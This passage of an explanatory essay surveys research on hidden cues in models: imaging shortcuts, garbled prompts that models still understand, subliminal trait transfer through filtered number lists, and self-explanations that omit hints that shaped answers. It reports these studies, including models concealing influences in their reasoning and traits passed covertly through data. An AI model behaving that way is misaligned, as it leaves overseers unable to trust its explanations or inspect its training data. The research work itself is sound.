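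A patient with features of 3 and 1 has a disease score of 4 (the sum) and a race score of 2 (the first minus the second). Another with features of 1 and 3 has the same disease score but a race score of −2. If the two features vary independently and by the same amount, the two scores are uncorrelated, so the diagnosis does not track race even though anyone can calculate race from the same features. In other networks, the same combination of features may determine both scores, so the diagnosis does depend on something tied to race. The test with a new last layer succeeds in both cases, so it cannot distinguish between them.

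Comparing error rates between groups has a similar weakness. In CheXpert, one of the two collections of chest X-rays that Glocker and colleagues used, Black patients were on average 5 to 8 years younger than the others. Fluid around the lungs appeared in 33% of Black patients' scans and 41% of White patients'. The networks' errors differed between groups, but part of the difference disappeared when the researchers resampled the test sets to even out such imbalances.

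A counterfactual edit to the cue for race would be more direct, but nobody can make one without knowing what the cue is and where it is.

### What knees and retinas have to teach

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) deliberately chose an absurd task. They trained ordinary image networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Dartmouth Health, which led the study, says these predictions have no medical basis, and Hill and colleagues traced the networks' success to several confounders.

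If people in one city drink less beer, and the hospital there uses a different X-ray machine, a network that detects the machine from knee X-rays can predict beer drinking better than chance. A specialist could study the knees for a year without finding a sign of beer drinking, because they contain none. Similar cues have turned up in studies with more plausible aims. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents a tool for detecting shortcuts in medical models, mentions a study in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip-fracture labels perfectly.

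Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reported a network that predicted a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye with an AUC of 0.93, although clinicians knew of no feature that would let them do the same. The network could have been using a cue that people can't perceive, but *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school students* describes some measurable differences. Women's photographs had higher green and blue values, and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was more oval. A statistical model built on measurements of this kind reached an AUC of 0.779 in young adults.

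In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a network to find signs that people could learn. This led them to nine hypotheses about how male and female eyes differ, which they tested on new photographs. The results supported five of them. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

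The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists judged sex no better than chance, and no better than 31 people without their expertise. Afterwards they did much better, with an effect size of 2.63, which means the improvement was more than two and a half times the typical spread in scores. The effect size doesn't measure what share of the photographs they got right. The cue had been visible to these doctors throughout their careers, but they hadn't used it because they didn't know what to look for.

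A newer study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), took precautions against the problem with the knees. Researchers trained a network to identify sex from 2,967 retinal photographs of patients whose diabetes had damaged their retinas. According to the Centre for Brain Health, they matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and the severity of the damage, so the network could not use those to tell sex. The network could still identify sex, but matching removes only the confounders that someone has thought of, and a difference between cameras, for instance, would remain.

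When a network uses a cue that nobody can see, an observer can test the cue rather than assume that it is meaningless or beyond human perception. She can turn each guess about the cue into a measurement, check the measurement on data from another source, and teach it to people to see whether they improve. The cue for sex in the retina has at least partly passed these checks. The cue for drinking beer fails because it is not about the knee. The cue for race in X-rays is still in between, since it works in several hospitals but nobody has been able to name it or teach it.

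For someone who wants to predict the model, though, a confounder is as useful as a real sign. A technician who can recognise the marks of each X-ray machine would learn nothing from them about a patient's drinking, but she might predict the network's answers about beer better than a knee surgeon could.

The ophthalmologists learned to judge sex, but their success is not yet evidence that they can predict the network, which may rely on differences other than the five that the researchers confirmed. To test this, someone would have to ask them to predict the network's answers, including on photographs that it gets wrong.

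## Testing language models with text whose meaning people cannot read

Unlike patterns in a photograph, which can be too faint for anyone to see, the characters of a text are normally all visible, but a reader may still be unable to work out how they affect a language model. She can test a suspected shortcut that is readable, such as the word "never" in a hypothesis, by editing it and watching the output, but in gibberish she cannot name a cue to edit. Some ordinary-looking text, such as a list of numbers, can also give a model trained on it a preference that no reader would expect.

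### Garbled sentences that models can answer from

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, looked for strings that seem like noise to people but from which language models can recover a sentence. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. The researchers shuffled the words of a sentence and inserted exclamation marks. A program then swapped one token at a time, looking for the string x with the highest value of

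sum over models M of log P_M(original sentence | x)

where P_M is the probability that model M, asked to restore x to normal language, writes the original sentence. They used two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, for this search. One sentence reported that the stock price of GoldMine Inc. had risen by 20% in a week. Its garbled version still contains "stock", "Inc." and "20%", but they sit among scraps of computer code and fragments like "baaelkrie".

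The researchers then asked models ordinary questions about the garbled texts. Some texts gave facts about invented things, so the models could not answer from memory. Others were 100 easy arithmetic problems. The table shows accuracy for five models that were not used in the search.

| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: garbled | Arithmetic: original | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: garbled |
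|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 29% | 63% | 58% | 18% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 35% | 65% | 97% | 21% | 41% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 98% | 73% | 93% | 91% | 32% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |

The search starts from the shuffled text, including its exclamation marks. On average, the models answered 54% of the factual questions from the shuffled text, so many of those questions required little more than finding the right word. Arithmetic is a better test because the model has to match each number to what it describes. On the arithmetic questions, the models averaged 27% with the shuffled text and 54% with the garbled text. The shuffled text contains all the original words, so the search must have added something useful, perhaps a better word order or fragments that carry meaning for models but not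 for people.

A comparison with human readers would have been useful, because some of these texts may be easier to read than they look. A patient person could probably find "20%" in the GoldMine string and say how much the price rose.

Duan and colleagues also trained chatbots on 1,000 instructions paired with good answers, after garbling the instructions but not the answers. A judge model compared these chatbots with ones trained on the readable instructions and chose the garbled-instruction chatbots 49.7% of the time on average, where 50% would mean that the two were equally good.

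A model can learn a lot from the answers alone, so that result doesn't show that the models understood every instruction. On a separate benchmark, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% after training with either readable or garbled instructions, and 58.2% after training with none. The instructions made a larger difference for Llama-3-70B, which scored 76.0% with readable ones, 74.8% with garbled ones and 63.1% with none.

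Another experiment gives better evidence that the garbled strings share patterns. Four models solved 31.8% of new garbled arithmetic problems after training on garbled problems, compared with 20.6% after training on readable ones. They had evidently learned something from the garbled training problems that applied to new ones.

### Picking words out of the noise

To see which tokens mattered, Duan and colleagues deleted them one at a time and calculated

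importance of token i = size of h(x) − h(x without token i)

where h is the activity in the model's final layer at the end of the text. In Llama-3-8B, tokens that also appeared in the original sentence were usually more important than the rest. The model's internal activity for a garbled text also became more like its activity for the original as it read the question, especially at words specific to that question. When the researchers translated the activity of middle layers back into words, they found some of the jumbled keywords in a more natural order, such as "He sold" for a text in which "sold" came before "He".

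The researchers conclude that models filter out noise and infer the meaning from the words that remain. This favours a partly human-like explanation, since a person would also look for familiar words and guess how they fit together. So does the finding that the strings worked much less well when the researchers barred the original words from the search. But the importance scores describe a general tendency, and a few unreadable fragments may still matter a great deal. An observer with one garbled prompt can check whether they do by deleting everything she cannot read and running the model again.

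### Prompts that activate different units

An earlier study, *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023), found less resemblance to human reading. It compared prompts written by people with prompts generated by a search program, using tasks such as naming the continent a place belongs to. A person might write "belongs to the continent of" after the name of the place. The program produced "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", which worked better. The study also tested prompts made of numerical vectors that correspond to no words.

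In the larger of their two models, OPT-1.3b, the human prompts produced the right answer 28.8% of the time, the machine-made words 46.1% and the vectors 58.0%. The researchers then recorded which of the model's internal units each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between two prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types.

When two human prompts activated similar units, the model also tended to give them the same answer (a correlation of 0.60). When one prompt was human and the other machine-made, the correlation was only 0.13. So if the model answers "Asia" to a machine-made prompt, an observer cannot infer that it reached that answer the same way it does from an English sentence.

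Kervadec and colleagues also found that the units typical of human prompts usually respond to ordinary words like "why" and "noticed", while those typical of the vectors respond mostly to punctuation, code and unusual characters. They suggest that only natural language engages a linguistic part of the network. The evidence about machine-made words is thin, because only four units in each model counted as typical of them. In the larger model, those units also responded to more ordinary words, and the prompt types overlapped more.

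The two studies can both be right, because they searched for different things. Duan and colleagues started from the words of a sentence and rewarded strings that models could turn back into it, which tends to preserve words with their usual meanings. Kervadec and colleagues used a program that rewarded prompts for producing correct answers, regardless of how they did so. The OPT models they tested are also small and old. A person's guess about how a model reads gibberish may therefore be fairly good for some strings and useless for others, and the person cannot tell which from the output.

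### A preference passed on through numbers

Sometimes the unreadable text is in the training data, and the test question is ordinary. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes every conversation) saying that it loves cats. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that is badly formatted or contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune (further train) a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

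Nief and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. When they kept the model's default system prompt for both training and testing the student, the share of answers that mentioned cats rose from 9.5% to as much as 39.0%. They report that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

The filter guarantees that the lists never mention cats. It is a reasonable but untested assumption that a reader would find nothing else in them. To see why it is reasonable, suppose that the instruction raises the probability of one particular number from 1.0% to 1.1%. No single list would look odd, and someone counting how often that number appeared would have to check about 38,000 numbers before the excess fell outside the range that chance produces 95% of the time. But 10,000 lists of ten numbers contain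 100,000 numbers, and training adds up many such differences at once. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of the effect usually require tens of thousands of examples.

### The need for a shared starting model

Cloud and colleagues found that a love of owls passed between models built from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They calculated one for each teacher:

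v = average of (activity with the instruction to love cats − activity with a neutral instruction)

As a student learned from the teacher's numbers, its activity shifted in nearly the same direction. Adding this shift to the original model made it favour the animal without any further training, and reversing the shift in the student removed more than half of the effect. When the researchers removed v from the teacher while it wrote its lists, students trained on those lists picked up almost none of the preference.

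On this account, v changes both which animals a model favours and, slightly, which numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can match the numbers most simply by learning v, which also makes it favour cats. In another model, the vector for cats changes the numbers differently, so learning to match the lists does not make that model favour cats. Consistent with this, steering a different model, OLMo, with its own vectors made it worse at predicting the lists Qwen wrote.

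The effect depends strongly, but not entirely, on a shared base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

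### Whether the effect is an artifact of LoRA

Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning comes from a popular shortcut in training called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ as it is and learns an addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

Here A and B are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can have. The researchers varied the rank from 1 to 512, with 10,000 lists and one learning rate (the size of each training step). Mentions of cats rose from 15.4% at rank 1 to 39.0% at rank 8, then fell to 1.8% at rank 512. Full fine-tuning had no effect. The best rank differed between animals, but the curve kept the same general upside-down U shape. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports a similar curve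 from experiments that AI agents ran.

Feng and colleagues replied that low ranks need a higher learning rate. Once they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the upside-down U disappeared and the effect was strongest at rank 1. They then showed that full fine-tuning also passes on the preference if the student sees enough different lists. The table gives some of their results for Qwen.

| Training | Animal | Lists | Answers naming the animal |
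|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | Cat | 25,800 | 87% |
| Full fine-tuning | Cat | 25,800 | 3% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | Cat | 10,000 | 0% |
| LoRA, rank 128, with a penalty on large weights | Cat | 10,000 | 78% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | Owl | 250,000 | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | Owl | 1,000,000 | 86% |

A low rank, a penalty on large weights and a larger dataset all make it harder for a model to memorise individual lists. Feng and colleagues suggest that the student model instead learns a simple change that fits all the lists slightly better, and that a preference for cats is such a change. Repeating 10,000 lists forty times did not have the same effect as adding new lists, which is consistent with this explanation.

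The researchers chose the learning rate at which each student showed the trait most strongly, so their results show what can happen rather than what usually happens. When they instead chose the rate that best predicted unseen lists, as an engineer might, students still picked up the trait for cats and dolphins at low ranks, but hardly did for owls and dogs at any rank.

The reply also does not resolve one of the original objections, Nief and colleagues' finding that the preference depends on the system prompt. Students trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned cats in 39.0% of answers with that prompt, but in 2.6% when the researchers removed it and 1.0% when they replaced it with one that named ChatGPT. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the default prompt used in training, so their results do not show that the preference persists when the prompt changes.

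Subliminal learning is therefore real and not confined to LoRA, but its strength varies greatly with the training method, the amount of data and the prompt. Predictions about which traits will pass through are also unreliable. Blank and colleagues found that preferences for frogs and rabbits did not pass through, and that steering vectors for them had no effect on the original model either. Feng and colleagues got both preferences to pass through strongly in the same model at rank 1 with a tuned learning rate.

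### What the student learns

Even someone who knew the teacher's instruction could misjudge what the student would learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) told some teachers to hate cats, then trained students on numbers from those teachers. When asked which animal they loved, these students named cats in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The students of cat-hating teachers had picked up the topic but not the dislike. The teacher's attitude did make a difference for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

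The numbers also affected generated images. When the researchers used a cat student to interpret prompts for an image generator, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often.

More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions. They removed any text with words related to spelling or counting letters. Training a student on the remaining answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when the researchers trained only part of each network. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. A person reading the teacher's remaining answers would presumably have found nothing about letters to learn from.

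In another experiment, the teacher replied in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on numbers, replied in French to 23.5% of such questions and to none with a man's name. The researchers also gave this student the teacher's probabilities for other possible tokens, which a reader of the numbers would not see.

### Checking what a model has taken from its data

Careful reading sometimes finds the cue. In *phantom transfer*, a related effect, the teacher answers ordinary questions in sentences, and a filter removes mentions of its favourite subject. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found subtle traces in such data that people could often identify. In data from a teacher that favoured Catholicism, about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A stricter filter roughly halved the effect in one low-rank test. An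 observer should therefore look for readable traces before deciding that a cue is unreadable.

A person who reads a model's training data and finds nothing harmful can't conclude that the data are harmless. She may learn nothing about cats from a list of numbers, but a model trained on it still might. Similarly, a prompt that means nothing to her may give a model a fact or a task. To test training data, she can compare a student model trained on the output of a teacher that has some trait with a control trained on the output of the same teacher without the trait. If only the first student changes, something in the data made the difference, even if nobody can identify it.

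Feng and colleagues recommend asking student models about everyday subjects as well as asking directly about their preferences, because many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but still brought up the teacher's animal elsewhere. A student's explanation of why it likes cats would itself need testing. The observer should also use the training method and system prompt that the finished model will have, because both can change the result. The same lists can have almost no effect on a fully fine-tuned student but a large effect on one trained at rank 1, and a preference that appears under one system prompt may vanish under another.

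## Using a model's explanations to correct the reconstruction

An explanation can sometimes reveal a cue that an observer failed to imagine. Nearly all the students named the snow after seeing which parts of the wolf and husky photographs had driven the predictions. But the snow was visible in the photographs, and anyone could recognise it. It is harder to explain a decision when the cue is absent from the inputs the observer looks at, or is something she would never think of.

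Saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an input, are one common kind of explanation. Another is the *self-explanation*, a language model's written account of why it gave an answer, which may come before or after the answer.

### Highlighted regions and unsuspected cues

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in training data and tested whether explanations would reveal them. In one case, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all children below the age of puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They also used stripes and a blurred background as cues, and ran the tests on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

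To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures from other classes and counted how often the label switched to the class that went with it. They kept networks that switched more than 85% of the time and compared them with ordinary networks that switched less than 10% of the time. The table shows how similar the saliency maps from four methods were for the tag. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

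| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Network that ignores the tag, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |
| The two networks, on pictures without a tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 |

The first row shows that a map can mark a visible tag that the network uses, and the second shows that it often marks the tag even when the network ignores it. With the simplest method on the dog photographs, the map for the network that ignored the tag came closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the map for the network that used it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the network by adding and removing the tag, but it is not yet evidence that the network relies on it.

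The third row covers an observer who doesn't suspect a tag and whose pictures contain none. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. Most of the values in that row are fairly low, so the two networks' maps did differ, but she would not normally have a second network for comparison, and a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. For the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the blur was present.

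The researchers also tested a method that measures how much an output depends on a concept the user chooses. When they asked about each cue directly, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they asked only about ordinary medical concepts, the results for the two networks looked alike, so the user has to suspect a cue before this method can find it.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

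| Explanation shown | Ordinary network, no warning | Network using the cue, no warning | Network using the cue, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept method rejected the bad network. Without a warning, the maps and concepts lowered its rating from 4 to 3 but left the ordinary network's at 4, so they seem to have raised some doubt. But 3 is the middle of the scale and would not necessarily stop anyone from using the network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposes another way to score explanations when the user doesn't know the cue, reaches a more favorable conclusion about some methods.

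### Hints that models do not mention

A self-explanation has an advantage over a map because a language model can describe any cue, including one nobody asked about. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether models do this. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they found that text suggesting a particular answer significantly shifted the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step reasoning didn't mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used hints to test reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

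*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives more recent rates for 12 open-weight reasoning models, based on 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. The model acknowledged the hint in both its thinking and its visible answer in 32.3% of these cases, only in its thinking in 55.4%, only in its visible answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the visible answers would have missed the hint about 67% of the time, compared with about 12% for someone who also read the thinking. The rates varied widely between models and between kinds of hint.

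How often a model admits to using hints means little unless we also know how often it blames hints that made no difference. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues measured both in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026) by asking models why they had given an answer that agreed with a hint. In half the cases the hint had changed the answer, and in the other half the model would have given the same answer without it. Some hints were a user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute, and others were cues added to exam questions, such as a professor's stated view. The table shows how often the models blamed the hint.

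| Explanation by | Opinion: changed the answer | Opinion: made no difference | Exam cue: changed the answer | Exam cue: made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, explaining the larger Qwen model | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

Claude Opus 4.8 attributed its answer to the opinion every time, which is the only reason it never missed an opinion that had mattered. Because its explanations of those answers didn't vary, they were as uninformative as the Qwen models' explanations, which didn't mention the opinion.

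*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is possible in principle, because a hint might lead a model to think of an argument that then produces the answer, and the written argument would then be a real cause. But an observer who took it for the whole cause would wrongly expect the same answer without the hint.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which is that hint tests only work on models that fall for hints, and better models do so less often. They propose measuring how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers, which doesn't require the model to make a mistake.

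### Whether self-explanations improve predictions

Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models yes-or-no questions based on real records, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. A simulator saw the question, the model's answer and a second record that differed from the first in at most two facts. It predicted the model's answer to the second, with and without the self-explanation. Their measure is

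normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If a simulator goes from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 10/30, or a third. Averaged over five simulators, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that wrote them, and the normalised gain was 11% to 36.5%.

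The researchers then replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The second model had no access to the first model's workings, so its explanation was itself a reconstruction.

| Models explained | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
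| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that the models' own explanations did better than an outsider's in every family, which they take as evidence of self-knowledge. The difference is reliable but small. If a simulator gets 30% of predictions wrong without an explanation, the largest advantage in the table, 4.3 points for GPT-5, raises accuracy by only 1.3 points. About nine tenths of the benefit came from having a plausible explanation, which an outsider could also write.

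In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge and altered them in seven ways, such as changing "all" to "some". Two language models acted as judges, and explanations raised the average score by about 0.30 for the weaker, GPT-3.5-turbo, and 0.15 for the stronger, GPT-4.1.

These gains look larger than they are, because a judge could decline to guess and Hong and Roth counted that as wrong. In one typical condition, explanations raised GPT-4.1's score from 66.0% to 80.9%. The share of questions it answered rose from 76.8% to 91.9%, but its accuracy on those questions rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. The gain would have been about 7 points if it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, and about 2 points if it had guessed as accurately on the declined questions as on the ones it answered.

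The 28 people in the study had to guess every time. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that is harder to explain. They ran models on prompts mostly from real chatbot conversations. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flagged unexpected behaviour, edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. Simulators had to predict whether a given edit would greatly change how often it occurred. Two Qwen models' explanations of their own behaviour, before any special training, did not improve the predictions of any of the five simulators.

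| | Mayne and colleagues | Hong and Roth | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Yes-or-no judgements from a few listed facts | Yes-or-no general-knowledge questions | Unexpected behaviour on open-ended prompts |
| Simulator sees without explanation | Question and answer | Question and answer | The whole exchange |
| Simulators | Five language models | Two language models; 28 people | Five language models, up to Claude Opus 4.8 |
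| Effect of explanations | 4 to 11 points | About 30 and 15 points for the models; 2 for people | None |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the task accounts for their disagreement with Mayne and colleagues. Their choice of cases supports this, because they collected behaviours that a capable model found surprising, and the obvious reason for such a behaviour was often wrong. With the patient records, a simulator mainly needs information about how the model weighs ordinary considerations, such as age against chest pain, and a self-explanation can provide that. Even among the records, results varied greatly by task, with an average normalised gain of 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had earlier found that faithfulness also depends heavily on the model and the dataset.

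The baselines also differ, and a simulator given the whole exchange may already have most of the information the explanation would add. Strong simulators also have less to gain because they can infer the ordinary reasons without the explanation, which fits the smaller gain for Hong and Roth's stronger judge. The type of model being explained probably matters less, since Mayne and colleagues found gains for Qwen models as well.

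### Training models to explain themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the two Qwen models on tens of thousands of the investigator's reports, each listing the causes of a behaviour and the edits that supported them. The trained models' explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones. The models had learned to make confident, specific claims about which edits would matter, but these were often wrong. A weak simulator could still benefit from them because its own guesses were poor.

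Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, had more success by rewarding a model when its explanation matched its behaviour. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct said that it would not respond to requests that invoke discrimination, then wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. After training, an outside model's success at using the stated rules to predict refusals rose from 36% to 92%. This is a narrower task than explaining surprising behaviour, because the model only has to state which kinds of request it will refuse.

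Larger models may also explain themselves better without special training. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to classify a text, make the smallest edit that would change their own answer, and then classify the edited text. The correlation between a model's size and how often its answer changed was 0.87, and each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points. (Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend among Qwen models but none among proprietary ones.)

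Kalyvas and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if the model's edit to the text changes its answer, but that change may not reveal much about the model. The tasks were natural language inference and judging film reviews. A model that replaces "wonderful" with "terrible" reverses the review's meaning, so any competent classifier should change its answer. Larger models may simply be better at rewriting text and at the task. The study also had no simulator, so it does not show whether the edits would help anyone predict the model's answers to other texts.

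### When an explanation only adds confidence

An explanation is most likely to mislead an observer when it gives the reason she would have imagined herself. Karvonen and colleagues describe prompting Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, in all 30 responses. Its stated reason was that the show had been a big hit, which most people would find natural. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

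The model's explanation that it chose the show for its fame does not independently confirm the guess of an observer who already thought so, though she would feel that it did. Language models learn from text in which people give reasons, so they can easily produce one that people find plausible, whether or not it affected the choice. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection and can be coherent but misleading.

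The average confidence of Hong and Roth's participants, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them, while their accuracy hardly changed. They were seeing the questions for a second time, which may also have made them more confident. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail in an explanation. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

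Making an explanation look more human can make it less faithful. In one version of their experiment, Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence for their answer before editing the text. The models then more often edited words that people had marked as evidence, but the edits changed the models' answers less often.

### Testing the explanation against one's own guess

An explanation can improve an observer's score only on inputs where it leads her to make a different prediction. For yes-or-no outputs, suppose that she changes her prediction on a share d of the inputs, and that the new prediction is right on a share q of those. Then

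gain = d·q − d·(1 − q) = d·(2q − 1)

A gain of 2 points could mean that she changed 4% of her predictions and was right about three quarters of those, in which case the explanation is worth following when it contradicts her. It could also mean that she changed 40% and was right about 52.5% of those, which is little better than tossing a coin and makes the explanation nearly worthless when they disagree. She needs to look at the disagreements directly to tell which is true.

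She should therefore write down her own guess before she reads the explanation, so that the explanation cannot influence the guess. She then looks for inputs on which the two predict different outputs, and runs the model on them.

Mayne and colleagues describe a case that could serve as such a test. GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. An observer might suspect instead that it was sparing the women. Both accounts fit the answer, but if the men and women change places, the model's explanation predicts that it will still go straight on, and the observer's guess predicts that it will swerve. When they were swapped, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, as the observer would have predicted.

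In another case, the explanation was more accurate than the obvious guess. Gemma-3-27B read a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. It actually returns values from 2 to 11, because the code multiplies by the first number and adds the second. The investigating model's explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had misled Gemma, whereas an observer might assume that Gemma had lost track of the arithmetic in a long program. If the observer were right, showing Gemma the function on its own should help and renaming the two inputs should not. Karvonen and colleagues found the reverse. Gemma still made the mistake about 93% of the time when it saw the function alone, but renaming the inputs "a" and "b" reduced the mistakes from 26 in 30 responses to 1 in 30.

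These counts come from repeated runs because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* recommends against treating a single run's output as definitive. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse, so the observer should collect the test answers in separate conversations, without asking for explanations.

Twenty disagreements are enough for a rough verdict. If the explanation were no better than her guess, it would be right on 15 or more of the 20 only about 2% of the time. She should also run the test with an explanation from another model that saw only the question and the answer. If that explanation does equally well, an outsider could have worked out everything in the model's own account.

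An explanation that passes the test may still name the wrong cue, because when it and her guess make opposite predictions, one of them has to come true. If she can't find an input on which the two disagree, the explanation gives her nothing new to test. She should then try changing things that neither mentions, such as the order of a list.

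## Intervening inside the model or changing its training

An observer who can't edit a cue in the input because she can't see or read it may still be able to switch off the part of the model that responds to it. A *mechanistic test* changes a model's internal activity to check whether a proposed cause of its output is the real one. If the observer is free to replace the model, she can also train a new one that depends less on such cues.

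### The steps of a mechanistic test

The observer starts with a proposed cue, such as the exclamation marks in the customer complaints. She looks for a component inside the model whose activity rises and falls with the cue. It might be a single unit or a direction in the activity of a whole layer. Finding one does not show that the model uses the cue, because, as Glocker and colleagues pointed out, a network can hold information that its output does not depend on. She therefore writes down a prediction that, if the model does use the cue, removing the component should move complaints from urgent to routine.

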